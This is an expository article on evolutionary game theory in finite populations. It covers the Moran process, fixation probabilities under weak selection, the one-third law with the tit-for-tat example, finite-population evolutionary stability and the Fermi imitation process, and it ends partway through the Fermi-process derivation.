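# Weak Selection and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Populations

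## Games, chance and selection in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought it into biology in the 1970s. They treated payoff as reproductive success, so a strategy with a higher payoff leaves more copies of itself. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2009) distinguish a genetic interpretation, in which the copies are offspring, from a cultural one, in which people imitate those who do better. The players do not need to be rational under either interpretation.

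Cooperation, or reducing one's own payoff to help another, is one of the field's central problems. The basic theory predicts that it disappears in infinitely large populations. Real populations are finite, so chance matters as well as payoff. A single cooperator among defectors has some probability of spreading its strategy to the whole population through reproduction or imitation. That probability is usually hard to analyse, but it becomes simple under weak selection, when payoffs affect reproduction or imitation only slightly.

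### The games

Two players each choose one of two strategies. The payoffs to the player named on the left are as follows, with the values for the donation game in brackets.

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | R (b − c) | S (−c) |
| Defector | T (b) | P (0) |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In the donation game, the simplest example, a cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, and a defector gives nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates this game with two people who can each donate blood containing a factor that the other lacks.

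R, S, T and P can also stand for the payoffs of any other two-strategy game. If R > T and P > S, each strategy is the best reply to itself, and the game is a coordination game. If R < T and P < S, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, and the game is a coexistence game.

The standard model of an infinite population is the replicator equation. It applies to a well-mixed population, one in which every individual is equally likely to meet every other. If x is the fraction of cooperators, and π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then x changes at the rate

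ẋ = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), with π_C = Rx + S(1 − x) and π_D = Tx + P(1 − x).

In a Prisoner's Dilemma π_D is larger than π_C at every x, so cooperators always decline. In the donation game π_C − π_D is −c. The benefit b cancels because cooperators and defectors receive help equally often. With c = 1 and a population that starts at 99 percent cooperators, the equation gives 50 percent after about 4.6 units of time and 1 percent after about 9.2. Coordination and coexistence games have another equilibrium at x = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P). It is stable in a coexistence game and unstable in a coordination game, where it separates the starting points that lead to one strategy from those that lead to the other.

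### The Moran process

The usual model of a finite population comes from population genetics. In an earlier model by Sewall Wright, whole generations replace one another at once. In 1958 the statistician P. A. P. Moran modified it so that births and deaths happen one at a time. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2004), Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues combined Moran's process with payoffs from a game.

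Take a population of N individuals, of whom i cooperate. Nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator meets i − 1 other cooperators and a defector meets i:

π_C(i) = [R(i − 1) + S(N − i)]/(N − 1)

π_D(i) = [Ti + P(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1)

Fitness is a mixture of a baseline of 1 and the payoff: f = 1 − w + w × payoff. The number w, the intensity of selection, runs from 0, where the game is irrelevant, to 1, where fitness equals payoff. Fitness has to stay positive, so negative payoffs put a lower ceiling on w. At each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The number of cooperators therefore rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. The probabilities of a rise and a fall are

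T⁺(i) = [i f_C/(i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × (N − i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(N − i) f_D/(i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × i/N

The superscripts distinguish T⁺(i) and T⁻(i) from the payoff T. Their common factors cancel in the ratio T⁻(i)/T⁺(i), written γ(i) from here on, leaving f_D/f_C.

Without mutation, a strategy that has died out cannot return, so a population that reaches i = 0 or i = N stays there. It must eventually reach one of these states, because from any mixed state there is a positive probability that a run of steps in one direction will eliminate one strategy, and over unlimited time such a run is certain to occur. Traulsen and Hauert note that in coexistence games the average time to reach one of these states grows exponentially with population size, so the eventual winner is of limited interest in those games.

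### The probability of takeover

Let φ(i) be the probability that cooperators take over when there are i of them now. Clearly φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. For the states between, φ(i) is the average of its values one step later:

φ(i) = T⁻(i)φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)]φ(i) + T⁺(i)φ(i + 1).

Subtracting φ(i) from both sides and rearranging gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Each increase in φ is the previous increase multiplied by γ. The first increase, from φ(0) to φ(1), is φ(1) itself, which is the fixation probability of a single cooperator, ρ_C. The second is ρ_C γ(1), the third ρ_C γ(1)γ(2), and so on. Together the N increases carry φ from 0 to 1, so they add up to 1, and solving for ρ_C gives

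ρ_C = 1/(1 + Σ ∏ γ(i)),

where the product runs from i = 1 to k and the sum from k = 1 to N − 1. The derivation uses nothing about the Moran process except that the count changes by at most one per step. It therefore serves equally for the Fermi process, in which individuals copy one another after comparing payoffs.

When w = 0, the case of neutral drift, every γ(i) equals 1, so the sum has N − 1 terms equal to 1 and ρ_C = 1/N. The result also follows without algebra, because if payoffs make no difference, each of the N individuals has the same chance of being the ancestor of the whole future population, and these chances must add up to 1. By the same argument, i cooperators take over with probability i/N.

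The case of constant relative fitness shows how much the outcome depends on chance. If a mutant's fitness is always r times that of the others, every γ(i) is 1/r and the sum is a geometric series, which gives Moran's formula ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). In a population of 100, the probability of taking over is 1 percent for a neutral mutant, 1.57 percent for a mutant that is 1 percent fitter, and 0.58 percent for one that is 1 percent less fit.

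### Three individuals, by hand

In the donation game with N = 3, b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.1, only two states are mixed. In the first, a lone cooperator meets two defectors and earns −1 on average, while each defector meets one cooperator and one defector and earns 1. In the second, each of the two cooperators meets one cooperator and one defector and earns 0 on average, while the defector meets two cooperators and earns 2.

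| Cooperators | Payoff, cooperator | Payoff, defector | Fitness, cooperator | Fitness, defector | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 11/9 |

The formula gives ρ_C = 1/(1 + 5/4 + 5/4 × 11/9) = 9/34, or about 0.265. The neutral value is 1/3.

The recursion gives the same answer directly. Steps that leave the number of cooperators unchanged only delay the outcome, so we can ignore them. In the remaining steps, the number rises with probability 1/(1 + γ), which is 4/9 from one cooperator and 9/20 from two. Hence φ(1) = (4/9)φ(2) and φ(2) = 9/20 + (11/20)φ(1), which give φ(1) = 9/34.

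The cooperator is at a disadvantage in both states, yet it takes over in about one of four attempts. Its payoff is 2 lower than a defector's in both states, while the replicator equation implies a difference of only c = 1. For general N, the payoff difference is −(c + b/(N − 1)). The extra term b/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own help, whereas a defector can receive help from every cooperator. This term vanishes as N grows.

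### Weak selection

The sum is easy to work out for three individuals, but with N = 100 it has 99 terms, the last a product of 99 ratios. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues observed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that the condition ρ > 1/N then requires solving polynomials of order N. They obtained a simple condition by letting w become small. In *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, Sample and Allen (2016) define a result as holding under weak selection if it holds to first order in w as w goes to zero, which means dropping terms in w² and higher.

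This turns products into sums. Write Δ(i) for the payoff difference π_C(i) − π_D(i). Then γ(i) is approximately 1 − wΔ(i), and a product of such factors is approximately 1 minus w times the sum of the Δ's. Substituting into the fixation formula gives

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × Σ (N − i)Δ(i), with i running from 1 to N − 1.

The first term comes from neutral drift, and the second is a small correction from the game. For the donation game with N = 3, the expression reduces to 1/3 − (w/3)(c + b/2). At w = 0.1 this gives 0.2667, compared with an exact value of 0.2647. At w = 0.01 the difference is only about 0.00002. It is harder to determine how small w must be in larger populations, a question researchers studied mainly from 2013 onwards.

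The approach comes from population genetics. Motoo Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962) began from the observation that a mutant's fate is "dependent not only on selection but also on chance". For a gene with a small constant advantage, Kimura expanded the fixation probability in the same way, as the initial frequency plus a correction proportional to the advantage. Kimura's *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968) gave an empirical reason to study the nearly neutral case. Comparisons of proteins across mammals implied that a lineage replaces one nucleotide pair roughly every two years. No mammal could sustain that rate if selection drove the replacements, so most of the mutations involved had to be almost neutral.

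That evidence concerns nucleotides, and the justification for assuming weak selection in games is looser. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, mention two possible interpretations. The game's effects may be small, or the game may be only one of many factors in reproductive success. An animal that shares food also has to escape predators, resist disease and find a mate, and a single round of sharing may have little effect by comparison. This is plausible for many behaviours but doubtful for some, such as a fight in which the loser may die. Researchers clearly also assume weak selection partly because it is convenient.

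The parameter w also differs from the geneticist's selection coefficient, which, as *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) explains, is the relative difference in fitness between two types, whereas w is an independent parameter that controls how much the game contributes to fitness. A strategy's advantage can therefore vary, or even change sign, as the strategy spreads, while w stays fixed. In an infinite population, w changes only the speed of change because it multiplies the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but in a finite population it sets the balance between payoff and chance.

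### Two standards of success

Researchers commonly use two comparisons. Cooperation is favoured over neutrality if ρ_C > 1/N, meaning that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect on payoffs. It is favoured over defection if ρ_C > ρ_D, where ρ_D is the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. Both standards are relative, so in a population of 1,000, a single cooperator that is favoured over neutrality may still fail to take over in more than 99% of cases.

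The second standard has a natural meaning when mutations are rare. The population is then nearly always uniform, and occasionally a mutant's strategy takes over. If both kinds of mutation are equally common, the population spends a fraction ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) of its time cooperating. The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of all the γ's, since ρ_D is the last of the N increases in the derivation above. In the three-person example, ρ_D is 55/136 (about 0.404), and the population cooperates about 40 percent of the time.

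The standards can disagree because they weight the stages of a takeover differently. Under weak selection, the approximation above makes ρ_C > 1/N equivalent to Σ (N − i)Δ(i) > 0. This sum gives the payoff difference a weight of N − 1 when the newcomer is alone and 1 when a single resident is left. The condition for ρ_C > ρ_D is Σ Δ(i) > 0, which weights every stage equally. A strategy that does badly while rare and well once common can therefore meet the second condition but not the first.

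Suppose three individuals choose between two conventions. Two followers of convention A earn 6 each when they meet, two followers of B earn 4 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. On average, a lone A-follower earns 2 less than each B-follower, while two A-followers each earn 3 more than the remaining B-follower. The plain sum of these differences is −2 + 3 = 1, so A is favoured over B. The weighted sum is 2 × (−2) + 3 = −1, so A is not favoured over neutrality. B does even worse, so both fixation probabilities are below the neutral value of 1/3. For large populations, the one-third law of 2004 gives the point at which a strategy in a coordination game passes the stricter test of being favoured over neutrality.

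Taylor and colleagues describe the case in which both fixation probabilities fall below 1/N as selection opposing change. They also found that both can exceed 1/N. This happens for population sizes from 30 to 649 in a coexistence game with R = 1.9, S = 1.1, T = 2 and P = 1, and with fitness equal to total payoff, because each strategy has an advantage while it is rare. Population size alone can change whether a strategy's fixation probability exceeds 1/N. In their coordination game with R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2, the first strategy's probability exceeds 1/N in populations of 10 to 76 but not in smaller or larger ones.

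In the one-shot donation game, the two standards always agree, and cooperation meets neither. Defectors are fitter in every mixed state, so every γ(i) is greater than 1 for any w above zero, and ρ_C is below both 1/N and ρ_D. A lone cooperator can still take over by chance, but weakening selection only raises its probability of doing so towards the neutral value of 1/N, not above it. For cooperation to be favoured, the payoff comparison has to change. This can happen when encounters are repeated, because players can then answer defection with defection, or when individuals interact only with their neighbours.

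## 2004: the one-third law

In 2004 Nowak and colleagues studied repeated encounters, in which a reciprocal strategy can sustain cooperation once it is common. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is harder to explain how such a strategy becomes common. In an infinite population of defectors, a small fraction of tit-for-tat players earns less than the defectors and dies out, so earlier explanations relied on several reciprocators arising at once or in a cluster. Nowak and colleagues found that in a finite population of size N, a single tit-for-tat player can have a probability greater than 1/N of taking over. In large populations, the condition for this simplifies to the one-third law, a rule for coordination games.

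### Deriving the condition

Let a single newcomer use the first strategy in the payoff table and let the residents use the second. To first order in w, the newcomer's fixation probability is

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × Σ (N − i)Δ(i),

where Δ(i) is the newcomers' payoff advantage when there are i of them. In the Moran process,

Δ(i) = [R(i − 1) + S(N − i) − Ti − P(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).

Each of the four payoffs therefore enters the sum with its own weight:

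| Payoff | Weight, summed from i = 1 to N − 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Σ (N − i)(i − 1) | N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 |
| S | Σ (N − i)(N − i) | N(N − 1)(2N − 1)/6 |
| T | Σ (N − i)i | N(N − 1)(N + 1)/6 |
| P | Σ (N − i)(N − i − 1) | N(N − 1)(2N − 4)/6 |

All four values share the factor N(N − 1)/6. The N − 1 cancels against the denominator of Δ(i), which leaves

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/6N) × [R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) − T(N + 1) − P(2N − 4)].

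For sufficiently small w, the newcomer is therefore favoured over neutrality if

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

The effect of population size is easier to see after collecting the terms in N − 2:

(N − 2)(R + 2S − T − 2P) > 3(T − S).

The right-hand side depends only on what happens when a newcomer meets a resident, since T − S is the amount by which the resident then does better. In a population of two this is the only kind of meeting, and the condition is simply S > T. As N grows, the left-hand side grows with it while the right-hand side stays the same. In the limit of large N, only the sign of the bracket matters:

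R + 2S > T + 2P.

In a coordination game, R − T and P − S are both positive, and the condition is that R − T is more than twice P − S. The unstable equilibrium, x* = (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)], equals one third when R − T is twice P − S and falls as R − T grows, so the condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3. Nowak and colleagues call x* the invasion barrier because newcomers must exceed this fraction of the population before they earn more than the residents. Under the one-third law, selection favours a single newcomer in a large population if the barrier is below one third.

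The inequality R + 2S > T + 2P also applies to coexistence games. In these games, the newcomers earn more than the residents when their frequency is below x* and less when it is above x*, so selection favours them if x* is greater than one third. Traulsen and Hauert state this threshold in words as two thirds, but their inequality gives one third.

Later work extended the law from the Moran process to many other update rules. But its derivation assumes a population of constant size. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that the law can fail in simulations of growing populations, where stronger selection can raise a newcomer's chances even when x* is one third or more.

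### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

The example used by Nowak and colleagues is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for n rounds on average. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. When tit-for-tat meets always-defect, it loses the first round and then defects for the remaining n − 1. The payoffs for the whole encounter are

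| | against tit-for-tat | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | R = 3n | S = n − 1 |
| Always-defect | T = n + 4 | P = n |

With more than two rounds, R exceeds T and the repeated game is a coordination game, even though each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The invasion barrier, x* = 1/(2n − 3), falls as the number of rounds n increases. This is because a tit-for-tat player earns 1 less against a defector than another defector would, regardless of n, while its advantage over a defector when playing against tit-for-tat grows with every extra round.

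Substituting the payoffs into the finite-population condition gives n(2N − 4) > 6N + 3, so the minimum number of rounds is

n > (6N + 3)/(2N − 4).

To be favoured over neutrality, tit-for-tat needs an average of more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than 3 in a very large population. In a population of two, no number of rounds is enough. The threshold for very large populations agrees with the one-third law, since 1/(2n − 3) is one third when n, the average number of rounds, is 3.

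For n = 10 the barrier is 1/17, or about 6 percent. The condition becomes 14N > 43, or N > 3.07, so weak selection favours tit-for-tat in every population of four or more. For n = 4 the barrier is 1/5, and weak selection favours tit-for-tat only in populations of ten or more.

In a population of 20 with n = 10, tit-for-tat starts at a disadvantage but is still favoured. A lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 per encounter, while defectors average 10.2. With two tit-for-tat players the gap falls to 0.3, and with three they earn 0.6 more than the defectors. When only one defector is left, the tit-for-tat players earn almost 15 more. Tit-for-tat must rely on chance to get through the first two states, but selection favours it in the other seventeen. The resulting advantage is modest when selection is weak. At w = 0.001, tit-for-tat has about a 5.2 percent probability of taking over, compared with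 5 percent for a neutral newcomer.

### Why intermediate populations are best

The weak-selection condition sets only a minimum population size for tit-for-tat, but when w is fixed there is also a maximum. Nowak and colleagues found that Nρ, the fixation probability relative to its neutral value, rises and then falls as the population grows.

The minimum comes from the term 3(T − S). In a small population, the defector who profits from a tit-for-tat player's first move is a large part of the competition, so helping it hurts the tit-for-tat player's relative position. In a large population, the same help is spread over many competitors and hardly changes anyone's relative position.

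The maximum arises because a barrier of 6 percent amounts to more individuals in a larger population. In the example with n = 10, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors only when they number more than (N + 20)/17. Below that threshold, selection opposes tit-for-tat, so it can spread only by chance. Three tit-for-tat players are enough to pass the threshold in a population of 20, but 61 are needed in a population of 1,000.

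The exact formula shows why this eventually outweighs the advantage beyond the barrier. The denominator of ρ is the sum of N terms, 1 and the N − 1 products of the γ's, and Nρ is greater than 1 when these terms average less than 1. Products for stages far beyond the barrier can lower the average only so far because they cannot fall below zero, but products for stages near the barrier can grow without limit. At w = 0.001 the largest product is about 1.03 in a population of 1,000 and about 18 in a population of 100,000. Tit-for-tat is no longer favoured over neutrality above a population of about 95,000.

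Taylor and colleagues' coordination game has the same pattern. They found that when fitness equals total payoff, selection favours the first strategy only in populations of 10 to 76. The barrier is 2/9, and weak selection would favour the strategy in every population of more than six.

The one-third law depends on the order in which the limits of weak selection and large population size are taken. The population size N can be large, but the selection intensity w must be small enough to keep Nw small. *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) reports that, when w is small, one third is the highest barrier at which selection can favour a newcomer in a coordination game. As Nw increases, this maximum falls, and in the limit of very large Nw no newcomer can cross any barrier, as in the replicator equation.

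### Why one-shot cooperation still fails

In the one-shot donation game, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The condition becomes

(b − c)(N − 2) − c(2N − 1) > b(N + 1),

and collecting terms and dividing by 3 gives

−b − c(N − 1) > 0.

This never holds, because b and c are positive. A larger benefit puts cooperators at a greater disadvantage, since a lone cooperator helps only its competitors.

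Other one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas give the same result. With T > R > P > S, both R − T and S − P are negative, so the left-hand side of (N − 2)(R + 2S − T − 2P) > 3(T − S) is never positive. The right-hand side is always positive, so the inequality cannot hold. Weak selection in a well-mixed population can favour reciprocators because repetition changes the game into one in which cooperation is the best reply to itself. Unconditional cooperators still fail to meet the law's condition, because they gain no more from repetition than defectors do.

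### Why the number is one third

Three years after the law appeared, Ohtsuki and colleagues wrote that nobody yet understood where the one-third came from. They explained it by counting whom the players meet during an invasion attempt, from the arrival of a single newcomer until its strategy dies out or takes over.

Under weak selection, the number of newcomers moves almost as it would under neutral drift. A neutral attempt spends N/j steps on average with j newcomers present. In a population of ten that is ten steps with one newcomer and about 1.1 steps with nine. Many of these steps change nothing, however. When there is only one newcomer, the usual event is that one resident replaces another. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore counted only the steps in which the number of newcomers changes, and found that an average attempt includes

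2(N − j)/N

such steps starting from j newcomers. In the population of ten there are 1.8 from one newcomer and 0.2 from nine, with a straight-line decline in between.

An elementary argument gives the same expression. A neutral newcomer's strategy reaches j copies with probability 1/j, for the same reason that it reaches N copies with probability 1/N. Each time the number of copies changes from j, it is equally likely to move down or up. After a move down, the strategy has probability 1/j of dying out before it returns to j. After a move up, it has probability 1/(N − j) of taking over before it returns to j. The chance that a given departure from j is the last is half the sum of these, or N/[2j(N − j)]. A strategy that reaches j therefore leaves it 2j(N − j)/N times on average. Multiplying by 1/j, the probability of reaching j, gives 2(N − j)/N.

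With j newcomers present, each newcomer can meet j − 1 others of its kind and N − j residents, while each resident can meet j newcomers and N − j − 1 other residents. Weighting these numbers by 2(N − j)/N and adding them up over the attempt gives totals in the following proportions:

| | Meetings with newcomers | Meetings with residents |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer | N − 2 | 2N − 1 |
| A resident | N + 1 | 2N − 4 |

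Under weak selection, in a population of any size, a newcomer is favoured over neutrality if and only if its average payoff over an invasion attempt is higher than the residents'. In a large population, both kinds of player meet residents twice as often as newcomers, so their average payoffs are (R + 2S)/3 and (T + 2P)/3. The coefficients of R, S, T and P are in the same proportions as in the original condition. One third is the average frequency of newcomers over the attempt, and it is below one half because most attempts end while newcomers are still rare.

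This explanation also shows when the number would be different. For a large population and any payoffs that depend on the newcomers' frequency x, Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the condition

∫ (1 − x)Δ(x) dx > 0, with x running from 0 to 1.

In games between pairs, Δ(x) is a straight line, so its weighted average equals its value at the average frequency, which is one third. When Δ(x) is curved, for example because a joint project yields nothing until enough people contribute, the calculation requires the whole integral, not just the value at one third.

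*Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) gives another proof by tracing individuals' ancestry. In its version of the rule, a rare strategy is favoured if, at a frequency of one third, its fitness would be above the population's average.

Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested that experimenters could use the rule in this form. Measuring a fixation probability means repeating an invasion about as many times as there are individuals in the population, whereas comparing fitness at one frequency requires a single mixed population. But the law applies when selection is weak compared with drift, and drift then also obscures the fitness difference. The comparison would therefore need many replicates, or a much larger population than the one whose invasions it is meant to predict.

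### Which of two strategies does better

Researchers still commonly compare fixation probabilities with 1/N to decide whether selection favours cooperation, as in the review *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026). For the first strategy to be favoured over the second under weak selection, Σ Δ(i) must be positive, and adding up the payoffs as before gives

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2).

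For large N this becomes R + S > T + P, which in a coordination game means x* < 1/2. Economists call a strategy that meets this condition risk-dominant. It is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. It also has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it in the replicator equation.

The inequality for finite N was known before 2004. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) traces it to work by the economists Kandori, Mailath and Rob in 1993. In their model, mutations are rare and random, but the strategy with the higher payoff always spreads. A population can switch conventions only if enough individuals mutate at the same time, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N. In the Moran process, a single mutation can be enough, because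 the mutant's descendants can increase by chance even while selection opposes them. The 2008 paper showed that the same inequality determines which strategy is more common at any mutation rate, and for some update rules at any intensity of selection.

They also explained that the finite-N condition differs from risk dominance because individuals do not play against themselves, so each meets slightly fewer of its own kind than the population contains. If self-play were possible, the condition would be R + S > T + P for every N. The difference can reverse the outcome in small populations. In their example, with R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1, the first strategy is more common when N is above 18, the second is more common when N is below 18, and the two are equally common when N is 18.

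For tit-for-tat against always-defect, the condition becomes n > 5N/(2N − 4). It requires fewer rounds than the comparison with neutral drift:

| Population size | Rounds needed to be favoured over defection | Rounds needed to be favoured over neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 3.94 |
| 100 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Very large | 2.5 | 3 |

In a large population with an average of 2.8 rounds, for instance, tit-for-tat is more likely to replace always-defect than the reverse, but both replacements are less likely than under neutral drift. Traulsen and Hauert give the full sequence of cases for coordination games. If x* is below one third, the first strategy's fixation probability is above 1/N and the second's is below it. If x* is above two thirds, the reverse is true. Between one third and two thirds, both probabilities are below 1/N, and the first strategy's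 is higher if x* is below one half.

Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that the risk-dominant strategy may be the one that pays everyone less. With an average of 2.2 rounds, a population of tit-for-tat players earns three times as much as a population of defectors, but x* is 0.71, so weak selection favours defection by both standards. In a large well-mixed population, the higher payoff that tit-for-tat players earn against each other carries no more weight than what each strategy earns against the other strategy.

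### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

Under the classical definition, which assumes an infinite population, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone uses it, selection eliminates any rival strategy introduced at a sufficiently low frequency. The residents' strategy is stable if P > S, or if P = S and T > R. Always-defect is therefore stable against tit-for-tat for every n, since P = n and S = n − 1.

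The definition takes no account of what happens if chance makes the rival common. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed two requirements for a population of size N, and called a strategy that meets both ESS_N. Selection must oppose invasion, meaning that a single newcomer has lower fitness than the residents:

S(N − 1) < T + P(N − 2).

Selection must also oppose replacement, meaning that the newcomer's fixation probability is below 1/N. Under weak selection this is the original condition with its sign reversed:

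R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) < T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

In a population of two, both requirements reduce to S < T. In a large population they become S < P and, for a coordination game, x* > 1/3, so the classical condition S < P is necessary but no longer sufficient.

With n = 10, always-defect meets the first requirement at every population size but fails the second when N is 4 or more. Tit-for-tat meets both requirements against always-defect when N is 3 or more. Under weak selection, therefore, only always-defect is stable in a population of two, both strategies are stable in a population of three, and only tit-for-tat is stable in larger populations. The classical definition counts both as stable at every population size.

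In small populations a strategy can be stable even if it is not stable in the classical sense. Taylor and colleagues give an example with R = 3.1, S = 1.02, T = 3 and P = 1, and with fitness equal to total payoff. In an infinite population the first strategy earns more at every frequency, so it is the only stable one. But only the second strategy is stable in populations of up to 30. Both are stable from 31 to 50, and only the first is stable above 50. When the two strategies meet, the player using the second earns 3 and the other earns 1.02. Switching to the second strategy lowers a player's own payoff by at most 0.1 per encounter and its opponent's by at least 2. In a small population, this spite improves the player's relative position.

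Taylor and colleagues also counted sixteen possible combinations of outcomes, since selection can favour or oppose invasion and replacement in each direction. They proved that eight of these cannot occur, for example because a strategy that selection favours both when rare and when common must also have the higher chance of replacing the other. The replicator equation has only three generic outcomes: one strategy dominates, both coexist, or each is stable against the other.

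If two players with different strategies earn the same payoff, T − S is zero and the population size N drops out of the replacement condition for any population larger than two. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) applied the two requirements to a coordination game of this kind and found that one of its strategies, procedural rationality, is stable in any finite population.

Stability in this sense describes selection and does not guarantee that a population will keep its strategy. Nowak and colleagues considered a rival that earns an enormous payoff against its own kind while the residents earn nothing against it. Such a rival almost certainly takes over once it has two members, so under weak selection a single newcomer succeeds with a probability close to one half, however large the population, even though the residents may be stable in the classical sense. If the payoffs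 and w are fixed instead, the probability of replacing a strategy with P > S falls to zero as N grows. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that the finite-population criterion likewise returns to the classical one under strong selection. Molina and Earn (2021) emphasise that the criterion also depends on the update rule, because fixation probabilities do.

With more than two strategies, a stable one must meet both requirements against each of the others. Tit-for-tat does not meet them against unconditional cooperation. Players using either strategy always cooperate with each other, so all four payoffs are 3n and a single unconditional cooperator takes over with probability exactly 1/N. Selection does not oppose this change, and defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators in every round.

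## 2006–2009: the Fermi process and its weak-selection limit

The Moran process has two drawbacks as a model of games. It restricts negative payoffs, because fitness has to stay positive, and its fixation probability becomes simple only when w is small. The Fermi process has neither drawback. In this process, an individual compares payoffs with a role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability

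1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the role model's payoff minus the individual's own. If the two earn the same, the probability is one half. The intensity of selection, β, can take any value from zero upwards.

### Origins in economics and physics

The economist Lawrence Blume brought this formula into game theory in 1993, in a model of players on a grid who interact only with their neighbours. Blume's follow-up paper, *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), describes how each player revises their choice at random moments in response to what the neighbours are doing. In the follow-up, players always choose the best reply. In the original model they are only more likely to choose it, and with two actions the formula above gives the probability. Game theorists call this rule the logit rule or log-linear learning, and it is still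 in use. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds how long players who follow it need to reach an efficient outcome.

In 1998 the physicists Szabó and Tőke used the same formula for imitation in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. A randomly chosen player picks a neighbour at random, compares the neighbour's total payoff with their own and may copy the neighbour's strategy. Szabó and Tőke included a noise level K, equal to 1/β, to allow "irrational choices", such as copying a neighbour who earns less. They chose the rule partly because it suited the approximation method they wanted to use.

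Under Blume's logit rule, players compare what each action would earn them, so they can take up an action that nobody else is using. Imitators compare their own earnings with another player's and can only adopt a strategy that is already present. Without mutation, a uniform population of imitators stays uniform, so a fixation probability exists under imitation but not under the logit rule.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) moved the imitation rule from the grid to a well-mixed finite population. In *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) say they wanted to connect the 2004 theory with common practice in computer simulations. The theory dealt with one newcomer under weak selection, whereas many simulations used strong selection and started with a sizeable group of cooperators.

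### Intensity of selection as inverse temperature

Physicists call the copying formula the Fermi function. It originally gave the probability that a particle occupies a state with a certain energy. The energy has little effect on this probability at high temperatures but determines it almost completely at low ones. In the Fermi process, the payoff difference replaces the energy, and β is the inverse of the temperature. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) also calls β the inverse noise.

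| β | Probability of copying someone who earns 1 more | Probability of copying someone who earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At β = 0 the process is neutral drift. As β approaches infinity it becomes strict imitation, in which individuals always copy a role model who earns more and never one who earns less. Chance then still affects how fast the population changes, but no longer the direction of change. The standard Moran process has no such limit, because individuals with lower payoffs continue to reproduce even at w = 1. Szabó and Tőke used K below 1, and so β above 1, which is far from weak selection for the payoffs in their game.

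Since only payoff differences matter, payoffs can be negative, and adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the payoffs.

### The exact fixation probability

At each step, one individual and one role model are drawn at random from a population with i cooperators. The number of cooperators rises if the individual is a defector, the role model is a cooperator and the individual copies. It falls if the roles are reversed and the individual copies. With Δ(i) again standing for the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors', the probabilities are

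T⁺(i) = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ(i)))

T⁻(i) = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(βΔ(i)))

In the ratio γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i) the common factors cancel, leaving 1 + exp(−βΔ(i)) divided by 1 + exp(βΔ(i)). The denominator is exp(βΔ(i)) times the numerator, so

γ(i) = exp(−βΔ(i)).

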